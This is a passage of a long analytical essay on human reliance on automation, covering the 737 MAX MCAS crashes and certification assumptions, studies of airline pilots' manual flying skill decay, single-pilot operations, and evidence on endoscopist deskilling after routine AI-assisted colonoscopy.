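The captain then said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches going back on. The crew made two very short electric trim inputs, which moved the stabiliser slightly in the right direction. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and drove the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0. The recordings end 23 seconds after that activation began, with the nose more than 40 degrees down and the speed at 500 knots.

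A separate problem in the automation caused the high speed. The autothrottle should have reduced power after take-off, but the false data kept it from changing mode, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The crew received no alert. The only sign was a mode display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The pilots were supposed to monitor this display, but neither mentioned the reading, which was an omission error.

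### Many alerts from one fault

A single bad sensor produced most of what the Ethiopian crew saw and heard. The stick shaker vibrated for nearly the whole flight. The captain's speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's. A master caution light came on with the label "anti-ice", because the damaged sensor's heater had also stopped working. Ground proximity warnings sounded when the aircraft sank.

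About a minute and twenty seconds after the first MCAS input, an overspeed alarm began to sound while the stick shaker was still warning of a stall, so the crew were being warned both that the aircraft was too fast and that it might be too slow. The captain's speed display was also contradictory, because it showed a false minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed. The crew called out the speed, but nobody reduced thrust. A pilot who had felt a stall warning since take-off might understandably hesitate to do so, although the recordings do not show what the captain was thinking.

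The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload pilots and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. The alerts on flight 302 also called for different checklists: one for the messages that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, another for the stick shaker, and a third for the moving trim wheel. The crew had to choose among them while pulling hard on the column, and no display showed which to do first.

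### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

Before a manufacturer can certify an airliner, it has to classify how serious each possible failure would be. The classification determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, the procedures and the training. Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser when it should not, and rated it "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB's 2019 analysis traces the rating to what Boeing assumed about pilots:

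- They would readily recognise the fault from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column.
- They could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act at once to relieve the force by trimming.
- If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the memorised procedure.

US rules and FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested them in a simulator. In the test, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom to respond to, with no stick shaker and no conflicting speed or altitude readings. The accident crews had to find that symptom among several others, some of which had started before MCAS first acted.

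Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News, reporting on a congressional investigation, says Boeing recorded this finding in six internal reports over several years but did not tell the FAA or its customers.

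One test pilot's slow response should have led Boeing to run more tests, even though it does not establish how long most pilots take. Commercial pressure discouraged this. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led that investigation, wrote that Boeing's leadership had planned since 2013 to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and marketed the MAX on that basis. They also quote a Boeing engineer who asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

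Boeing had in effect treated d, the override formula's term for the chance of a correction, as practically 1. Three crews met this fault in service, and one landed safely. Three cases are far too few to estimate d, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that any trained crew would handle the failure in seconds.

The FAA made a similar assumption after the Lion Air crash. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that US authorities concluded 99 crews in 100 could respond successfully within ten seconds. Yet the FAA's analysis projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody fixed the fault. Even a 1% failure rate can be unacceptable when crews across a large fleet will encounter the fault many times. The FAA relied on its directive to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

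The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. The first would require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever it had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training if that assumption did not hold. The second would extend this requirement to the makers of all other US-certified airliners. The third asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem. The fourth called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and the fifth for rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods. The sixth called for design standards for cockpit tools that would identify the most urgent action when many alerts sound together, and the seventh for a requirement to install the tools.

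A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out in 2002 that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate human error in operating a particular design.

### The dispute over flight 302

The Ethiopian investigators concluded that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, and they called the system's activation "unrecoverable". SKYbrary lists their ten contributing factors, all of which concern the design, the certification, or the training and information that Boeing supplied. The investigators found that the bulletin and the directive had not worked as intended. They also faulted Boeing for not addressing safety questions from Ethiopian Airlines, since answers might have reduced the crew's confusion.

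The NTSB agreed that MCAS started the accident but disagreed that the crash was inevitable, because it thought the crew could have recovered with the procedures that existed at the time. It wanted the report to list the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust as causes too, and the airline's failure to prepare them as a contributing factor. When Ethiopia published its final report without these comments, the NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of releasing them itself.

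The BEA, the French agency that had read out the flight recorders, took a similar position. In comments published with its summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, it accepts the findings on MCAS but objects that the Ethiopian report hardly examines the crew's actions before MCAS activated. Under the stall warning procedure, the crew should have disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, but the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA also notes that the new information on MCAS was distributed only through a document system, so the airline could not check whether pilots had read and understood it.

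The captain's attempts to engage the autopilot may have been more reasonable than they look. The airline's training manual recommended using the autopilot to reduce workload in abnormal situations, and Boeing's bulletin described the trim fault as occurring only in manual flight. A pilot who had read both could have seen the autopilot as protection, though nothing in the recordings shows that the captain reasoned this way.

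The evidence favours the NTSB on the narrow question of whether the aircraft was recoverable. The electric trim worked every time the captain used it, even near the end, and MCAS did not act while he held the switch. The BEA reports that crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force was gone, though they were not in danger and recognised that such long inputs are uncommon in normal flight. The earlier Lion Air crew had used electric trim against several MCAS inputs before cutting power to it, and could then trim with the manual wheel.

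The crew's mistakes do not necessarily explain the accident as well as the design does. The NTSB argued in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error, and that this failure made error more likely. A captain who gets most of the procedure right 38 seconds into the emergency and still loses the aircraft has very little margin for error. The Ethiopian report understates what the crew could have done, which makes it less useful to other airlines, because pilots can learn to trim first and then cut power to the trim motor.

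### What changed afterwards

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It acts once for each high-angle event instead of repeatedly, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board accepted Boeing's new safety assessment, dated August 2020. These changes address the accidents more directly than better instructions would have, because a crew that misdiagnoses the fault now has time to correct its mistake.

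Boeing also stopped trying to avoid simulator training. MAX pilots now have to practise in a simulator, including on the manual trim wheel, before they fly the aircraft.

The rules on pilot response changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews set priorities. When that date came, Congress exempted the MAX models still awaiting certification. In return, Boeing must add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning, and retrofit both to MAX aircraft already in service.

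The FAA revised its main rule on system safety in August 2024. In 2026, manufacturers assessing how dangerous a failure is can still assume that pilots will respond correctly, provided that the crew can recognise the failure and the response takes no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing relied on much the same conditions when it rated an MCAS failure "major", so the protection they offer depends on how realistically a manufacturer tests whether they hold.

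## Keeping airline pilots able to fly by hand

Aircraft certification still relies on pilots to respond correctly when automation fails, but they get little practice at flying without it. The FAA estimates that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to a US Transportation Department audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. The auditors also found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots fly manually.

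Research on how flying skills fade predates modern cockpits. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly. The pilots became significantly worse at cognitive skills such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal. The researchers concluded that pilots need to practise cognitive skills frequently, however well they have learned them, but hand-eye skills only occasionally.

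Airline pilots fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' hand-eye and cognitive skills. They expected hand-eye skills to hold up, and thought cognitive skills might too if pilots followed the computers' work closely enough to keep practising in their heads.

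### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

The NASA-led team recruited 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew simulated flights around Memphis, an airport new to most of them. Another 747 pilot acted as copilot and did whatever the participant delegated, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

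The pilots flew with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle followed a route stored in the flight management computer. At the middle level, the pilot moved the controls by hand but followed the flight director's commands, with the autothrottle on. At the lowest level, the pilot flew on "raw data", using the basic instruments to decide how to move the controls and thrust levers. All 16 pilots had trained this way early in their careers, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

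The pilots' handling was rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, they missed 8% of assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on autopilot, 23% when following the flight director by hand and 15% when flying by hand on raw data. Altitude errors of more than 300 feet rose from 2% on autopilot to 10% in both manual conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant. On the approach, the few pilots who left the correct path to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Speed control was weaker in the missed approach, the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when the pilots missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds.

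The pilots did much worse at navigation when the researchers took away the flight management computer and had them use radio beacons and a printed chart, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent they had read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

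To test whether pilots recognized instrument failures, the researchers secretly disabled the alerts that normally announce them. In three separate events, they made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked on a problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
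| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or approached a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. The cockpit had a second, correct altimeter. The five pilots who did not look at it all left their altitude, as did seven who did look. These 12 pilots followed the faulty altimeter and disregarded the flight director, which counts in the override formula as spoiling a correct output.

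In the airspeed event, which resembled the failure on Air France 447, all but one pilot flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the others between four and 13 times. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better in any of the three events. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

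### Why thinking faded more than handling

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots to classify their thoughts. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which means that mind-wandering statistically accounts for about 30% of the variation in those errors. They also had more stall warnings in the airspeed event, with a correlation of 0.76, but did not handle the aircraft less precisely.

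Casner and colleagues attribute the pattern to practice. The pilots had repeated the hand-eye skills until they no longer had to think about them, and skills of that kind last. Keeping track of a route takes continued mental work, which an airline crew can still do, and is supposed to do, with the computer on. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, the pilots should make their own rough estimate and compare. A pilot who programs the route and then thinks about something else gets no practice. Automation was supposed to give pilots more time to follow the flight, but some appear to spend that time thinking about other things.

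The explanation is consistent with the 1971 findings, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so they inferred the decline from what the pilots remembered of their training. A pilot who concentrates poorly might both daydream while the autopilot is flying and navigate badly, without having lost any skill.

Sixteen volunteers flying one type of aircraft are also a weak basis for percentages. Six wrong headings in 16 attempts is 38%, but the true rate among such pilots could plausibly be from 15% to 65%. The small sample also makes the encouraging results on handling less certain. Speed errors on the arrival nearly tripled when pilots took over from the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand, and a larger study might have found that difference significant.

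*Flying the Needles* tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, each of whom flew a precision approach on raw data. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy much better than time since flight school did. These results add to the evidence that hand-eye skills erode without practice, though the Casner experiment suggests that navigation and diagnosis erode more.

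### Pilots returning after a break

The pandemic took many pilots out of the cockpit altogether. *Pilots haven't flown in months, and they're making mistakes* (Whitley and Kotoky, 2021) describes one who came back and forgot to start the second engine before take-off, then aborted the flight. Missing a step in a procedure is the sort of lapse the 1971 research would predict.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the FAA, compared three groups of eight pilots: one still current, one that had last flown six to 12 months earlier, and one that had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737.

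Pilots who had been away still understood how an aircraft flies and remembered the local terrain and traffic, but they had more trouble with the automation. They knew what information they wanted from the flight management computer but could not always remember where to find it, and those away longest were more likely to engage the wrong autopilot mode. During the climb, pilots who had been away took five to eight seconds longer to act on a controller's request. All 24 pilots still met the altitude limits on the descent and landed from stable approaches. When 11 of the absent pilots returned five months later, one had to abandon the landing because the aircraft was not properly configured.

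This study examined the effect of time away from flying, whereas the 747 pilots had been flying regularly. It included no system failures, and its comparisons are tentative because each group had eight pilots. However, half of the participants programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, and current pilots did no better than the others, so regular flying evidently does not maintain a skill that pilots seldom use on regular flights.

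Pilots may not notice their own loss of skill. Lubold and colleagues found that some participants described their actions inaccurately. One pilot who had been away for more than a year admitted having had "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier study in which airline pilots rated their instrument skills highly, then flew every test manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. An airline that offers extra practice only to those who ask for it will probably miss some of the pilots who need it.

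### What regulators require and what they only recommend

US regulations require airlines to train pilots in manually flown manoeuvres, including departures and arrivals, engine failure on take-off, stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed. The FAA only recommends that pilots practise manual flying on ordinary flights. The recommendation is in its flightpath management circular, AC 120-123, which does not have the force of law.

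The FAA circular encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially a whole flight. Pilots should practise with different combinations of automation, including with the autopilot, flight director and autothrust all off. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night. It also opposes quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

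The circular's advice on which skills to practise is close to the Casner results. The FAA counts navigation, calculation and problem-solving as part of manual flying, and it reports that accidents and incidents show a pattern of manual flying errors linked to weak cognitive skills. It warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not reveal a pilot's real ability. As one alternative, it suggests a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from a controller.

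EASA's advice is more cautious. Its safety bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025, SIB 2013-05R1) updates one from 2013. The recommendations are not mandatory either; EASA did not think the problem serious enough to justify a binding safety directive. EASA encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that the FAA allows for extensive manual flight in normal operations, and says that airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise. Policies in Europe range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

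It also calls for airlines to use flight-data monitoring to check whether manual flying leads to larger or more frequent deviations. This monitoring analyses recorded data from routine flights and flags any flight that exceeds set limits.

### Practising with passengers on board

Monitoring may discourage pilots from practising manual flying. Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airlines at a training conference in late 2025, in work developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) quotes a comment from the survey that pilots' fear of deviating and showing up in the monitoring data "is quite high" and limits their manual flying. Other comments were that many airlines discourage or prohibit practice on passenger flights, and that less experienced pilots practise less.

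The survey went to heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, so it reflects managers' views of what pilots fear. Most favoured practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed on whether to make any of it compulsory. Thirty per cent admitted knowing little about how well their own pilots fly manually. All the European airlines said they did know, and that they trained manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights. These percentages come from a small sample. Halldale gives its size as 22 airlines in one place and 23 in another, and also gets the number of the FAA circular wrong, so its details need some caution.

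If the comment about fear is right, monitoring data could mislead an airline, because pilots who keep the autopilot on to avoid a flag will show fewer deviations than colleagues who practise flying by hand. A separate analysis that Advani described, at one airline outside Europe, shows a better use for such data. It found that 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, although the landings were not necessarily bad. A training department could work on that habit without treating each flight as an offence.

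Practice with passengers on board carries some risk. In the 747 simulator, pilots flying the arrival by hand missed one assigned altitude in ten, by more than 700 feet on average, an error that matters in crowded airspace. A simulator removes the danger and is the only sensible place to rehearse a stall or a false airspeed reading. But Advani argues that simulators are forgiving and leave out real weather, live traffic, fatigue and surprise. No study described here shows how many accidents practice on ordinary flights would prevent, so the benefit is harder to estimate than the risk.

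Choosing carefully what to practise can reduce the risk considerably. On a quiet departure in good weather, a crew has time to notice and correct an error, and can engage the autopilot if the workload rises. Casner and colleagues doubt that following the flight director by hand is enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, so some of this practice should be on raw data, without the flight director. Cognitive skills seem to need more practice, but pilots can work on them with the autopilot engaged. For example, a pilot can estimate the descent point before looking at the computer's figure, or name the next heading from the chart. Casner and colleagues also cite evidence that computer-based simulators help maintain such skills, but they are less sure that pilots can learn to monitor better.

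### The value of a second pilot

The copilot in the 747 experiment kept quiet about errors. On a real flight, a colleague who saw a different altitude on the other altimeter would be expected to speak up. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. A later step would be to have only one pilot on board.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot flying alone in cruise is as safe as two. This does not prove that one pilot is less safe. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, and some results were reassuring. In one simulator experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they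 had just cut short a rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Other results supported keeping two pilots at the controls. In the same experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A pilot called back from rest may be groggy for up to 35 minutes. The researchers found no instrument that detects a pilot's incapacity as reliably as another pilot does. A companion study of single-pilot flights, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites US records from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and similar operations there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

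EASA accepted the conclusion and intends to require evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial with two pilots before it considers reducing the crew. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that EASA described single-pilot airline flying as "not foreseeable in the next decade". The companion study warns that the automation needed to replace a pilot may leave fewer chances to practise manual flying. This could make the remaining pilot less able to take over.

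A second pilot also cross-checks the first one's actions and decisions. If each pilot independently catches half of a system's errors, together they catch three-quarters. The benefit is smaller when the same display misleads both, and there is none if the one who notices an error stays silent. Pilots checking their own work alone benefit least, because whatever caused a mistake may also hide it. In one of the EASA simulator trials, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The error went uncorrected until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together.

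## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection without AI after routine use of AI

Airlines mostly need a simulator to find out how well pilots manage without automation. Colonoscopy clinics can measure doctors' unaided skill during ordinary work, because they may switch an AI system on for some patients and off for others. That skill matters even when the AI is on, since the doctor has to find whatever it fails to mark. In 2025, researchers reported that after four Polish centres began using AI routinely, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than before.

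During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly drawing the tube back. The endoscopist looks for polyps (growths on the lining), and especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can develop into cancer. Removing adenomas early prevents some cancers.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Endoscopists miss about 26% of adenomas, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). Each extra percentage point in the detection rate is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk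 of interval cancer, a cancer that appears after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (GI & Hepatology News) reports Dutch data that show a similar association for cancers diagnosed more than four years after the examination. For screening, professional societies set a minimum rate of 25% in Europe and 35% in the United States.

The AI draws green boxes on the live video, as Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) describe in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. It cannot mark a polyp that a fold hides from the camera, so the doctor still has to bring the whole lining into view.

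### The fall in detection

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced an Olympus detection system in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. After that, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

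| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 284 |
| After introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 | 224 |
| After introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 | 253 |

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms made almost no difference to the estimate, and the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

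If the 3% rule applied here, a fall of six points would raise the risk of interval cancer by about a fifth. That may be too pessimistic, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies, and these are the ones most likely to become cancer. But advanced adenomas are uncommon, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

With AI, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This rate was higher than their rate without AI in the same months but lower than their rate before they adopted it, though chance could explain either difference. If both differences are real, AI made up for about half of the decline in detection without AI.

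The 25.3% detection rate with AI is surprisingly low. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these centres from 28% to about 34%. Either the doctors themselves were searching less well, even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas than women. The later group's median age was also three years lower, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for both sex and age. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

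This problem is serious because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The study covered only diagnostic patients, and their number rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. People further down a waiting list may have had milder complaints and fewer adenomas. Most of the second period fell after the suspension, so the AI and the additional patients arrived at almost the same time.

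The near-doubling also suggests a heavier workload, and hurried doctors may look less carefully. However, the screening colonoscopies had stopped, so the total workload may have changed much less. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou considers an important gap (Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

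How procedures were selected for AI is a smaller concern. If doctors had chosen when to use it, they might have left it off for patients they expected to be healthy, but the date of the procedure determined its use. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. Even perfect random assignment would only have made the two later groups similar to each other, and the main comparison is between the later patients examined without AI and earlier patients.

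The study also had no comparison centres that did not use AI. As the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out, a seasonal change or a longer trend could therefore have produced the same fall. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates, by 8.4 points from 29.4% and by 12.1 points from 39.7%. At the other two, which started at about 22%, it fell by 0.8 and 3.8 points. Better doctors may have more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to drop afterwards anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

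The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, two-thirds of them in colonoscopies performed by the women. A general effect of AI on attention might be expected to be spread more evenly across doctors, although with so few doctors it need not be.

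Another result slightly favours a change in the patients over deskilling as the explanation. In patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 in both periods. Less careful doctors should have found fewer in these patients too, whereas an influx of patients without adenomas would leave the average unchanged. The estimate is too imprecise to decide between the two explanations, but the screening suspension alone leaves deskilling unproven.

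### Lost skill, less effort or different habits

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Their explanation describes reduced effort more than lost ability. Losing the ability within three months would be surprising, since the doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI. Even pilots who did not fly for four months kept their well-learned hand-eye skills, though their cognitive skills declined.

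Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a different interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who rely on AI to point out polyps may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging what they find. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Their interpretation is plausible, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors improved at anything else.

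Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was on. They infer that doctors wait for the AI's cues instead of searching systematically. But the experiment only measured behaviour with AI, so any effect on later work without it is a guess. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry about sessile serrated lesions, precancerous polyps that look different from ordinary adenomas and were not counted in the Polish detection rate.

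In their reply, three of the Polish study's authors agreed that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They also agreed with a third correspondent, Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced endoscopists matters, but said there was little evidence on it. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said researchers still had to establish whether the effect was real.

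### Randomised trials of AI

The evidence that AI helps while it is on is much stronger. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), a Danish trial with near-random assignment, found rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. The gain was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors. However, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial with very experienced endoscopists, found no gain.

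Budzyń and colleagues question whether such trials measured AI's benefit accurately. The doctors who examined the control patients often used AI on other patients in the same months. If that made them worse at searching without AI, the trials compared AI with an artificially low standard and exaggerated its benefit.

A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals is a good test of this objection. In the study, reported in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 42 randomly chosen facilities received AI devices and 97 served as controls. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the controls. The control facilities did not have the devices, so AI is unlikely to have made their doctors worse, yet the facilities with AI still did better. The study did not record which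 colonoscopies used the AI, so it can't show how doctors performed without it. But unlike the Polish centres, the facilities with AI ended up well above their earlier rate.

It is still uncertain whether the extra detection prevents cancer, so the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the technology in 2025. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, most of the additional adenomas were tiny. Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. AI could raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. By the same reasoning, a fall in unaided detection could mean that doctors are inspecting less thoroughly,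 even if the adenomas they miss are small.

### Studies that followed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients found to have a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be calculated without laboratory results. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

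For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between those periods was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one (0.69) is unlikely in this group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients. But their study cannot show that lost skill returns, because they did not measure unaided detection during the AI period. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience over about two years, which could have hidden a loss.

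The closest match to the Polish situation is a Japanese study, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). One hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and doctors worked both with and without it for three years. In 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI, and did not change significantly among the rest. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, contrasts this result with Poland's but wrongly describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when the Polish study included no inexperienced ones.

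Henry and East noticed that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it (1.8% against 0.7%), and suggested that the AI's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, because cancers averaging 20 mm across are hard to overlook. Their explanation is more plausible, although the case numbers they give do not match the percentages. It also implies that the matching left out something important about the patients.

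Bainbridge's concern about trainees was that they may never acquire the skill. The direct evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors trained with AI and three trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer on the inspection. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, its estimate is less precise than that sample size implies, because one unusually careful doctor among three could produce the difference.

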